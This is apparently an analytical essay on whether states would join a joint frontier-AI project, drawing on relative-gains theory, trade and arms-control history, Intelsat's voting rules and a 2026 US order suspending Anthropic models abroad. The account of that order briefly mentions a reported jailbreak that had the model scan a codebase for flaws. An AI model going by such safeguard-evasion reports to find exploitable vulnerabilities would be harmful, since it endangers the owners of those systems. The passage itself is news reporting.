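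Even bitter enemies may hold out for such reasons. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that Washington should not give up the resulting bargaining power without getting much in return. He was willing to bear the cost of an arms race because he thought the Soviets would have to back down first.

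If states are unsure how badly the others need a deal, the one with the least to lose holds out longest and tends to win. The most stubborn member of an AI consortium may therefore be the one with the best outside option, and it may also be the least afraid. But the others could go ahead without it, a risk that a state in a two-sided negotiation doesn't face. France and Germany threatened to do this when talks with Britain over the European single market stalled in the 1980s.

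### Telling the two explanations apart

Under Fearon's definition, a relative-gains problem exists only if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both sides, because at least one fears what the other will later do with its gains. This requires both that the partner cannot credibly promise not to exploit its lead and that the states cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance between them.

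In the example where A loses little by coercing B, A cannot make that promise, but the two can easily find a better division. If A gives up slightly more than 0.4 units, B will end up with more than 4 even after A coerces it, so B joins. If they fail to agree on such a transfer, their problem is one of ordinary bargaining.

Fearon complained that scholars on Grieco's side had never explained when states would be unable to reach a suitable division of gains. Grieco had replied to a similar criticism that states sometimes do receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to expect them to routinely solve the problem by bargaining. Fearon suggested that very cautious states that cannot tell who will gain most might prefer no deal to any division on offer. Frontier AI fits this quite well, because nobody can say in advance what a new model will be able to do or which member will gain most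 from it. The threat of retaliation may not help either, because by the time one member misuses its lead, another may be too weak to strike back.

Hard bargaining over shares is therefore poor evidence of relative-gains fears. Better evidence would be a state permanently rejecting a deal that beats its outside option, or making itself worse off to reduce its partner's gain.

Concerns about fairness complicate the test. *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager's survey experiment on international disputes, found that in certain conflicts the public's approval of a president depended on whether the compromise divided the disputed good fairly. Leaders who wanted approval had reason to prefer an even division and to gamble on war if offered less. They might therefore reject a profitable but lopsided deal even if they expected no future danger from it. One way to separate fairness from fear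 is to see whether the state would accept the same split from a harmless partner.

| What a state does | It only wants more for itself | It fears its partner | It objects to unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands a larger share | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has the smaller share |
| Finally refuses a deal that beats its outside option | No | Yes, if the partner's lead is dangerous enough | Yes, if the split is unequal enough |
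| Pays to shrink its partner's gain | No | Yes | Perhaps, to even things out |
| Accepts a lopsided split from a harmless partner | Yes | Yes | Often not |

Documents can help where behaviour is ambiguous. Fearon would want them to show leaders fearing that a specific disadvantage would later expose their state to military danger or extortion by the other state.

Fearon points out that states rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they think nobody could enforce, so studies of negotiations may understate the fear of cheating. Such studies should similarly understate fears about relative gains. Two governments that deeply fear each other may never begin talks about a joint laboratory, so there would be no dispute over its site for historians to study.

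### Trade codes and the FS-X fighter

In his main test, published in 1990, Grieco compared how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes agreed in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979. The codes were meant to limit barriers other than tariffs, such as rules that favour domestic suppliers in government purchasing. Some codes worked much better than others during the 1980s, and Grieco argued that the Community held back where it expected the Americans to gain more.

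If Grieco was right about the European Community's calculations, unequal gains did obstruct cooperation. But Fearon found little evidence that either side feared military threats or extortion, and Grieco seems to have accepted that military considerations were not at issue. Officials who only wanted to protect European manufacturers would also have stalled on the Tokyo Round trade codes.

Michael Mastanduno's 1991 study of American policy toward Japan covers industries closer to AI: aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan was an ally, but by the late 1980s many Americans thought it was overtaking them in advanced technology.

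In 1988 the United States and Japan agreed to develop a fighter, the FS-X, together. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries would lead the work, starting from the American F-16, and American firms would do about 40 percent of the development. Early in 1989 members of Congress and Commerce Department officials objected that Japan would use what it learned to build airliners that would compete with Boeing's. The new administration of George H. W. Bush renegotiated the terms, securing about 40 percent of the production work for American firms and restricting Japan's access to some of the F-16's software. In May 1989 the Senate let the agreement stand by 52 votes to 47.

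Asking for production work was ordinary bargaining. The software restrictions look more like an attempt to reduce Japan's gain, because they forced Japanese engineers to write their own software without improving the joint aircraft. But the American government would also have withheld the software if it had cared only about Boeing's future sales. The evidence of relative-gains fears would be stronger if Washington had given up something it valued to keep the knowledge from Japan, even where no American firm stood to lose business.

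Washington threatened trade sanctions to make Japan open its government satellite purchases to foreign suppliers, as American satellite makers wanted, and Japan agreed in 1990. In high-definition television, Japan had a long head start, but the Bush administration turned down American electronics firms that asked for public money to catch up. Worry about Japan was widespread in Washington, but in this case dislike of subsidies outweighed it.

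Mastanduno himself wrote that "the immediate concern was not military security, but economic well-being". Liberman complained more generally that earlier studies had exaggerated the importance of relative gains by confusing policies meant to make a country safer with policies meant to make it richer. The same distinction limits what Matthews's condition can explain. A partner's head start in aircraft or chips may compound and ruin a country's own firms, which is reason enough for its government to resist. But the government fears relative gains in Fearon's sense only if it expects the partner to use the resulting strength against it.

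American chip controls are better evidence than any of these trade disputes. The US government accepted lost sales to slow a rival's progress, and it defended the policy in terms of military power. The case passes the test, but it involves two states that were already preparing for a possible war and had no joint project to protect.

### What experiments add

Unlike historical studies, experiments can control the size of each side's gains. David Rousseau's *Motivations for Choice* (2002) tested both camps' assumptions on individuals. Participants' concern for relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent they faced and the situation. Many fit neither camp and aimed for equal outcomes or combined several goals. The effects of the opponent and the situation fit Powell's argument. The effect of personal beliefs is harder to reconcile with it, because it means two leaders in the same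 position could judge the same partner's lead quite differently.

A 2017 survey experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim varied whether Americans and people in a partner country would gain or lose from a trade policy. Respondents generally put American gains first, as a person with k = 0 would. But some of those who saw trade as a contest between countries preferred a policy that helped Americans and hurt the partner to one that helped both. Their preference looks like a positive k toward trading partners in general, rather than toward a military enemy. A more demanding question is how many American jobs they would give up to make the partner lose.

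*Fair is Fair* (2015) combined a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on interwar diplomacy among Britain, France and Germany. It starts from the psychological finding that some people care much more than others about fairness and reciprocity. If that applies to ministers too, a change of government could alter how a state reacts to an unequal deal, even if nothing about its partner has changed.

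A survey respondent loses nothing by wishing a foreign country ill, whereas a minister who rejects a profitable project has to explain the loss to hospitals, companies and the finance ministry. But ministers also have intelligence services and defence staffs whose job is to imagine how a partner might misuse its lead. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what voters might object to than to how large k would be for ministers.

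### Inside an AI project

The members of a project like EFAI have little reason to fear one another. The history of trade talks suggests that a credible deadline or a payment elsewhere in the budget will settle most of their disputes better than elaborate security guarantees.

In a project that includes the United States, the other members' motives would be harder to identify, because they would have ordinary reasons to bargain as well as some reason to fear a partner's relative gains. It would be a sign of fear if a member were willing to accept a weaker shared model to keep a particular partner from using a stronger one, or if it opposed giving that partner extra computing time that would otherwise go to waste.

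Members' sensitivity to relative gains (k) can also change after everyone has signed. A member may be relaxed about its partners while the shared model mainly helps scientists, but become alarmed once the model can disable a power grid or speed up a partner's own AI research. New capabilities can also reopen bargaining if they shift relative power, because the stronger side then has grounds to ask for new terms. A division of gains that satisfied everyone at the start may therefore be tested by a rise in k that nobody planned for.

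## Whether the leading AI power would join

So far, the worried states have mostly been those that are behind. The leading power has a different worry, which is that a joint frontier project could make it better off but still end its lead. EFAI has gone ahead without the United States. MacAskill's and Belfield's plans need the United States to take part, because its allies would have nothing to join if it preferred to carry on alone.

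### What the leader gives up

Suppose the leader gets 9 and its partner gets 3 if they work separately, while a joint project gives each of them 12. By joining, the leader gains 3 and the partner gains 9. If the leader values each unit of its lead at k, staying out is worth 9 + 6k to it. Joining is worth 12, because it would no longer have a lead. The leader therefore joins only if k is below 0.5.

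This stretches Grieco's formula, which he meant for gaps that disadvantage a state. A leader that feared only falling behind would choose 12 over 9. The extension is reasonable if the leader sees its lead as a safety margin, since a state that is level with its partner can later fall behind. But a leader probably puts a smaller k on its margin than a weaker state puts on a deficit of the same size.

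The leader can also ask for more than half of the 24 units.

| Leader gets | Partner gets | Remaining lead | Leader joins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | k is below 0.5 |
| 13 | 11 | 2 | k is below 1 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | k is below 2.5 |
| 15 | 9 | 6 | k has any value |

If the leader gets 15 and the partner gets 9, the leader keeps its lead of 6 and the partner triples its payoff. The partner has no relative-gains objection either, since it is 6 behind whether or not it joins. By Fearon's definition, the two states have no relative-gains problem and only need to agree on a bargain.

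But somebody has to hold the partner to 9, and the project mostly produces knowledge. A partner whose engineers have the weights and know how to train the next model may soon gain much more from them than the agreement provides for. The leader may also compare ratios, as Mosher suggested states do. Alone, it has three times as much as its partner, but with 15 against 9 it has less than twice as much. To keep the three-to-one ratio, it would need 18 against 6. The partner would then be 12 behind and would refuse if its own k were above 0.5.

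All this assumes that the leader compares itself with its partner, but the United States compares itself mainly with China. Suppose China gets 7 on its own, and a joint project with allies raises the American payoff from 9 to 12. The American lead over China grows from 2 to 5, so a larger k now strengthens the case for joining. If there is a probability q that China steals the model and also reaches 12, the expected lead is 5 − 5q, which is smaller than the solo lead of 2 only if q is above 0.6. That is a high probability of theft, and the calculation favors the solo project by assuming that nobody could steal from it.

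### The case for joining with allies

MacAskill's note for Forethought contains the fullest list of reasons for the United States to join. Allies would share the cost and contribute researchers, who might otherwise become reluctant to help build a system that left America wholly dominant. The project could give the United States priority access to advanced chips and persuade chipmakers and their equipment suppliers to expand. In his draft, the United States would pay 52 percent of the cost and hold the same share of the votes, so it would still decide most things.

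He also lists threats that allies could make if Washington refused. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and governments could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. Allies could also start their own "Airbus for AGI". If, in the example, such measures cut the leader's solo payoff from 9 to 7 and American retaliation cut the partner's from 3 to 2, staying out would be worth 7 + 5k to the leader. It would then accept an even split if k were below 1, whereas before k had to be below 0.5.

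Carrying out that threat would also hurt the partner, which makes it less believable. Belfield thinks an allied project without the United States could give allies some leverage, but points out that East Asian allies depend on America for their defence against China. Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds that Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips. The paper advises allies against using their own place in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation.

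MacAskill thinks a project is more likely if American leaders expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, because they would then accept larger sacrifices and other governments would make more extreme threats. He leaves out that a lead would also be worth much more if AI were about to improve itself, so k would rise along with the gains from cooperation. Leaders who expected AI to matter about as much as electricity would have less reason to make sacrifices for a joint project, but they would also mind sharing it less.

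### The case for staying out

The allies' money is the weakest reason to join, at least for now. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Leicht's middle-power project would cost less than that over four years. The allies' money would matter more if MacAskill is right that a single training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

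The United States can also get some of the benefits without sharing a model. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 24 signatories, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to models, and Japan, South Korea and the EU have all signed. It gives the United States much of the supply-chain cooperation that MacAskill offers as an incentive, without giving its partners a vote over a frontier system.

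Washington may object to allies building a separate project. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar states from taking part in both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a European or Japanese project. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

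Security is a more serious obstacle than money. Belfield worries that every additional government gives spies another way in, and cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed wartime atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. To reduce this risk, Belfield's plan would keep the computing clusters in the United States under American guard. That physical control would reassure Washington, but its partners fear it.

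Belfield also concedes that the American government "may simply not want to share" access or benefits with anyone. Such a government would refuse even the 15–9 split, even though refusing would mean paying for everything itself.

The companies would also influence the decision. Belfield estimates that nationalising them at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and expects expropriation to meet strong legal and political resistance. So a partnership would have to leave them a good profit. Even if their investors don't care whether Canada catches up with the United States, they will care if Canadian competitors receive technology the investors funded.

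### The June 2026 cut-off

Allies learned in June 2026 how quickly Washington could take frontier AI away from them. Anthropic had recently extended access to Mythos, its most capable model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for general use, with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards.

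On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the company had a licence. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding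 and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department based the controls partly on a rule against diverting technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the danger had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do in cyberattacks, but it knew of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had long held in published opinions that remote access to software was not one.

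Allied leaders met the following week at the G7 summit in Evian. Semafor reported that the EU took the order as proof that it needed "technological sovereignty", while Canada's leader warned against relying on a few American companies. The European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder. Euronews (2026) wrote that the order confirmed the fear that Americans could cut off access to their best technology at a moment's notice.

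At the summit, though, the Europeans mostly asked to regain access to the American models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron explored ways to supply the best models through "trusted partners", and The National (2026) expected European governments to lobby for that status. The EU joined Pax Silica late the same month, although France had at first opposed it.

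On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later the department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

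### Security policy or fear of partners?

The episode is weak evidence of relative-gains fear, because there is little sign that the US government accepted a loss in order to hold its partners back. It otherwise meets the test, since the United States made itself worse off. Americans lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and foreigners lost it too.

The terms of the settlement are the best evidence that Washington was not trying to keep its allies behind. If it had wanted to hold back Germany or Japan, better safeguards and early federal testing would not have persuaded it to give them the model back. It also asked the allies for no concession. Leicht's explanation fits better. He thinks the administration was worried about domestic cybersecurity, used export controls because no other instrument could force a shutdown so quickly, and did not seriously consider the effects on allies.

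Restrictions at home support this reading, because a government that restricts its own companies is not mainly trying to get ahead of its allies. Officials also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

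Two facts are weak evidence for the opposite view. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, but a government worried about cyberattacks would naturally start with hospitals and power companies at home. A Commerce Department spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), also described the department's work as ensuring that America "remains the global leader in AI" while protecting its security, but the department's spokesmen routinely talk about American leadership.

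The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this dispute led some to suspect that the government had singled the company out. The government had not published its order or its reasons when Just Security wrote, so outsiders could not rule this out.

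America's later treatment of Britain is more suggestive. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its testers had helped look for weaknesses in Fable before the launch. Reviewing models first would not in itself shut Britain out, but in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the administration's unpublished framework for new models prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

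Allies deciding about a joint project may care less about the motive for the June order than about its demonstration that they could lose American models overnight. A partner's payoff of 3 outside the project may come largely from using rented American models. The order therefore makes a guaranteed place in a joint project more attractive, but it also makes an American guarantee harder to believe. It also weakened MacAskill's argument about talent, because it locked foreign researchers out of models that their own employer had built.

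### How long the lead would last

The leader gives up little by sharing a lead it would soon lose anyway. In the example, suppose the partner would climb from 3 to 6 without help. Staying out is then worth 9 + 3k to the leader, so it accepts an even split if k is below 1. If the partner would reach 8 by itself, the leader accepts an even split if k is below 3.

By one measure, the American lead is short. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026 (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Any ally with enough chips can download and run Kimi, so by this measure losing access to American models could set it back by about three months at most.

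In cyberattack and defence, where a lead is most worrying, the gap looks wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real lead is probably longer than three months. METR estimates that progress across all developers is now 1.4 times as fast as before, so three months bring as much progress as a little over four did earlier.

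The lead in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total, but it does suggest that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs.

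China is fourteen times behind in its data centres but only three months behind in its models. This is probably due in part to "distillation", which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The French AI and Digital Council (2026) says that Chinese laboratories almost certainly used it to close much of the gap. If so, the small gap between models depends on American companies selling access to their best ones. If they stopped, or found a way to block distillation, the difference in computing power would matter more.

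Winter-Levy and colleagues use the name "Chokepoint World" for a future in which progress is fast and the best systems are far better than cheap alternatives. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access. This is a problem for a joint project because Washington would give up the least by sharing when its lead is worth little, and allies would then have little reason to pay for a place.

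### A project with China

Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals cooperate on the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, but Belfield regards these as mainly scientific ventures, while frontier AI has large military uses. The risk of espionage and model theft is also very high. MacAskill leaves China off his list of founders because he presumes Washington would refuse.

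Theft is a form of cheating, and inspectors and good security might limit it. The military objection would remain even if China kept every promise, because China would then have the model lawfully and could use it to plan operations against the United States. In the earlier example, where China gets 7 alone, the United States would give up a lead of only 2 by sharing equally, so it would join if k were below 1.5. That limit is higher than with a partner that gets 3 alone, but k is likely to be far higher when the partner is China than when it is Canada.

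Neither the United States nor China has proposed joint development in its recent statements on AI. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name comes from President Trump, who dislikes the term "AI"; the Chinese government calls it an AI dialogue. Both governments' descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), cover talks about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

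This is close to what Belfield recommends for adversaries. An allied project could give China redacted safety tests, or evidence that the project was not running secret training. China would learn something about American intentions but very little about how to build the model, so the exchange would hardly change the gap in AI capabilities.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has once before offered to put a decisive technology under international control while it was ahead. On 14 June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. It would also inspect all countries and license harmless uses. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security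 Council could veto.

The order of the steps favoured the leader. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its full knowledge. The Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans were still armed. President Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

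Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

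The case for the American offer depended on how long the country's nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up within three or four years. If they were right, the United States was trading a lead it would soon lose for lasting controls on every country's bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the monopoly might last up to twenty years, which made the trade look much worse. Congress was reluctant to share even with allies, and in August 1946 it ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada.

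The plan also shows how the 15–9 split can fail. A partner accepts the split if it expects to stay at 3 outside the project. But if it expects to draw level with the leader at 9 on its own, joining gives it the same 9 and leaves it 6 behind, so it refuses for any k above zero. Stalin had good reason to expect to catch up, because he already had a bomb programme and spies to help it. China, three months behind by Raschka's measure and building its own chips, could reason the same way about any project that Washington designed to preserve the American lead.

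## Votes, vetoes and control of the project

A joint frontier project has to decide what to train, whom to serve, when to release a model and which uses to forbid. Each of these decisions can shift power between members. A model trained mainly on software helps a member with a large cyber command more than one that wanted better weather forecasts. Opening a model to companies, or releasing it early, favours members with large software industries and data centres ready to run it. Bans can also affect members unequally, since a rule against using the model to plan cyberattacks does not constrain a state that never meant to launch any.

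### Why a fearful member wants a veto

As before, A and B would get 4 each alone, while together A would get 10 and B would get 6. During the negotiations, A offers B a choice between a payment of 1 and a veto over new models. Both know that the project may one day make a breakthrough. It would be worth 20 more to A, which has the data centres to exploit it, but only 1 more to B.

If B ignores the gap between them, it takes the payment. It would approve the breakthrough anyway, so the payment leaves it 1 better off whatever happens. If B has a sensitivity coefficient (k) of 0.4, it values the two offers like this:

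| | B takes the payment | B takes the veto |
|---|---|---|
| No breakthrough | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Breakthrough | −0.4 | 4.4 |

B now prefers the veto if it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above about 27 percent. A larger payment would raise that figure, but the two states would have to agree on the amount before anyone knew how big the breakthrough was. With a veto, B can wait until it knows the size before deciding whether to block anything.

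Even with a veto, B would allow the breakthrough in return for about 3.7 of A's extra 20 units, provided A had something to give that B valued that highly.

However, a request for a veto, like a demand for a larger share, is weak evidence of fear, because a member with a veto can trade its consent for concessions. The evidence would be stronger if B refused every offer, or asked for a veto only over the few decisions that could make a partner dangerous.

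A veto also cannot undo what has already happened. If A's engineers are already using a new model inside the project to speed up their research, B gains little by blocking its public release, so a worried member would want a say before training starts.

### The arithmetic of MacAskill's plan

In the plan that MacAskill drafted for Forethought, votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52 percent, and the other eight founders together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. Later investors can buy the remaining 23 percent.

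Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major ones need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine.

| Who agrees | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| All nine founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
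| The United States and all non-founders | 85% | Passes | Fails, with only one founder in favour |

The United States can therefore decide every ordinary matter by itself and block every major one. With the votes of all the other founders, it reaches 67 percent, a third of a percentage point more than it needs to pass a major decision. If one of those founders dropped out, the United States would probably need votes from other countries.

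The partners' main protection is that any four founders can block a major decision, even if together they hold only 7 or 8 percent of the votes. No single partner has a veto, so a government that fears the United States has to find three other founders that share its objection.

MacAskill's list of major decisions includes the choice of the company that builds the AI, limits on the values it may have, deployment, the release of weights, the expulsion of would-be members and changes to the treaty. The budget, the size of training runs and the choice of research topics are not on the list, so the United States could settle them alone.

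The list also doesn't mention permission for a member to train a large model of its own. Members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and the project could move that threshold. The United States could allow an American run and refuse a German one, unless the members treated such approvals as enforcement, which does count as major. This may be the most alarming part of the plan for a partner worried about relative gains.

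All these figures assume that every share carries a vote, but companies and individuals could buy some of the 23 percent, and MacAskill gives them no votes. If the project left their shares out of the count, the United States would hold two thirds of the votes by itself once these investors had bought 22 of the 23 points. If they had bought all 23, it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent.

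Unsold shares would have the same effect if nobody could vote them. Since MacAskill proposes selling the 23 percent in stages, the United States might be strongest at the start, when the project chose its developer and set the first limits on the model's values.

The other founders could still block it by withholding their agreement. But the draft treaty in MacAskill's note requires only two thirds of the votes and omits the count of founders, so the United States could at times make every major decision alone, including changes to the treaty. A partner that looked only at the 52 percent would miss this. It looks like an oversight, and adding one sentence to the treaty would fix it.

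### Intelsat's first voting rules

MacAskill borrowed much of this from Intelsat, the satellite consortium. In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a global system by itself. It chose a joint system mainly to gain a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

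Votes under the interim arrangements of 1964 depended on each country's expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0, and its nineteen shares add up to exactly 100, so 60.1 is probably an error. Britain came next with 8.4 percent, followed by France and Germany with 6.1 each.

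The United States held 61 points, enough to win any ordinary vote alone, but the governing committee could not meet unless members with at least 8.5 more points attended. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 points beyond the American 61. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so even with all three, the United States needed the support of European members holding at least 4 points.

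That protection weakened if the committee was still deadlocked after sixty days over certain decisions about the first satellites. The extra requirement then fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together. The Europeans could delay the early system for two months, but they could not stop it if those three sided with the Americans. The United States had insisted on bringing all three into the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

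New members diluted the existing members' shares, but the treaty limited newcomers to 17 percent in total. The American share, initially 61 percent, could therefore never fall below 83 percent of that, or about 50.6 percent.

The United States had more than votes to control the project with, because Comsat, the company that held the US share, also managed the whole system. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to build and signed most of the contracts. The other members could reject a proposal, but they usually had to choose among options that Comsat's engineers had prepared. An AI company that ran a joint project's training would be in much the same position.

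### The renegotiation and the 40 percent cap

In exchange for these terms, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the members aimed to have them running a year later. The talks opened in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The interim rules stayed in force throughout, so the side that benefited from them had little reason to hurry. Forethought says the American negotiators had wanted to prolong the interim period as long as possible.

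Under the permanent agreement, no member of the new board of governors could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the satellites. The other governors divided any excess equally. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) lets the board decide a matter of substance if either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes agree, or all but three governors agree, whatever their share of the votes.

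With 40 percent, the United States could block the first kind of majority, because the others together had only 60 percent. It could block the second kind only if three other governors joined it. It therefore lost both the power to decide alone and its absolute veto. A separate assembly gave every member state one vote. Comsat's management contract was to end six years after the agreement took effect.

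MacAskill's plan is much closer to the interim rules. His 52 percent is only slightly above the old American minimum, and he too would leave permanent arrangements for later, with a deadline of five years after the project built AGI or 2045, whichever came first.

The delay suited Europe in the 1960s because everyone expected its technology to catch up and its bargaining position to improve. With AI, the partners may be in their weakest position five years after AGI if the American lead has compounded. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects to grow more dominant. A cautious partner would ask for the first treaty to include the eventual cap, with a date before AGI.

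### Power outside the voting rules

The United States also had the rockets. Europeans wanted their own regional communications satellites but relied on American launches. Under a draft of the permanent agreement, Intelsat's assembly would judge whether a separate system would do the organisation serious economic harm. The draft left unclear what would happen if neither side got two thirds of the votes.

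In January 1971 the American diplomat U. Alexis Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, proposed to Comsat's president that Washington back the American delegation's preferred reading. Under that reading, the Europeans would have to persuade two thirds of the assembly, and failing to do so would count as a finding against them. Washington would promise a launch in advance only if they won. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that they could win against American opposition.

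The United States and Monaco each had one vote in the assembly, whose findings were only recommendations. The United States could still expect to get its way, because a failed vote would count in its favour and it owned the launchers. Europe later built its own rocket, Ariane.

Chips and data centres are an AI project's equivalent of the rockets. A partner that wins a vote on release gains nothing if the host country can refuse to run the model. MacAskill's plan therefore adds shared keys and shutdown switches to the votes.

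### Equal votes, weighted votes and a lead nation

Belfield compares several ways to run a joint project. One is to give each state an equal vote, as in the general conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This reassures small members, because no partner can outvote them by being rich, but it worries the member that pays most and has most to lose. If the nine founders in MacAskill's plan each had one vote and decided by simple majority, five could order the release of model weights that the United States wanted to keep secret.

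The same rule is much less troubling among EFAI's members, who have little reason to fear one another.

Weighting votes by payment shifts the fear from the leading power to its partners. The leading power can put in half the money without worrying that others will give away its technology. But its partners' share of the votes shrinks as it pays more, so a member that is already ahead can buy more control over the next model. Intelsat's 40 percent cap partly solved this problem. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also reduce it by giving every state some basic votes and adding more for larger contributions.

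Belfield thinks all these arrangements risk either gridlock or an American defeat, and expects the United States to insist on making the decisions itself, with the allies informed or consulted. The allies would negotiate terms before joining, raise objections along the way and leave if they were unhappy enough.

His model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which produced the F-35. The United States leads the programme, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies share the cost. The partners fall into three tiers according to how much they pay. Those in higher tiers get more technology, better chances to bid for subcontracts and an earlier place in the queue for aircraft. Britain was the only partner in the top tier.

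The tiers ease the leader's fears of being outvoted and of leaks, since the leader can decide how much each partner learns, but they don't reassure a partner that fears the leader. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey had no vote to block the decision.

Ranking the partners can also make them suspicious of one another, because a state in the second tier can see which neighbour receives technology that it does not. A tiered arrangement also needs an obvious leader. Partners that are nearly equal compete for the leadership, as the French company Dassault's claim to lead a joint European fighter suggests.

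| Rule | Fear it calms | Fear it feeds |
|---|---|---|
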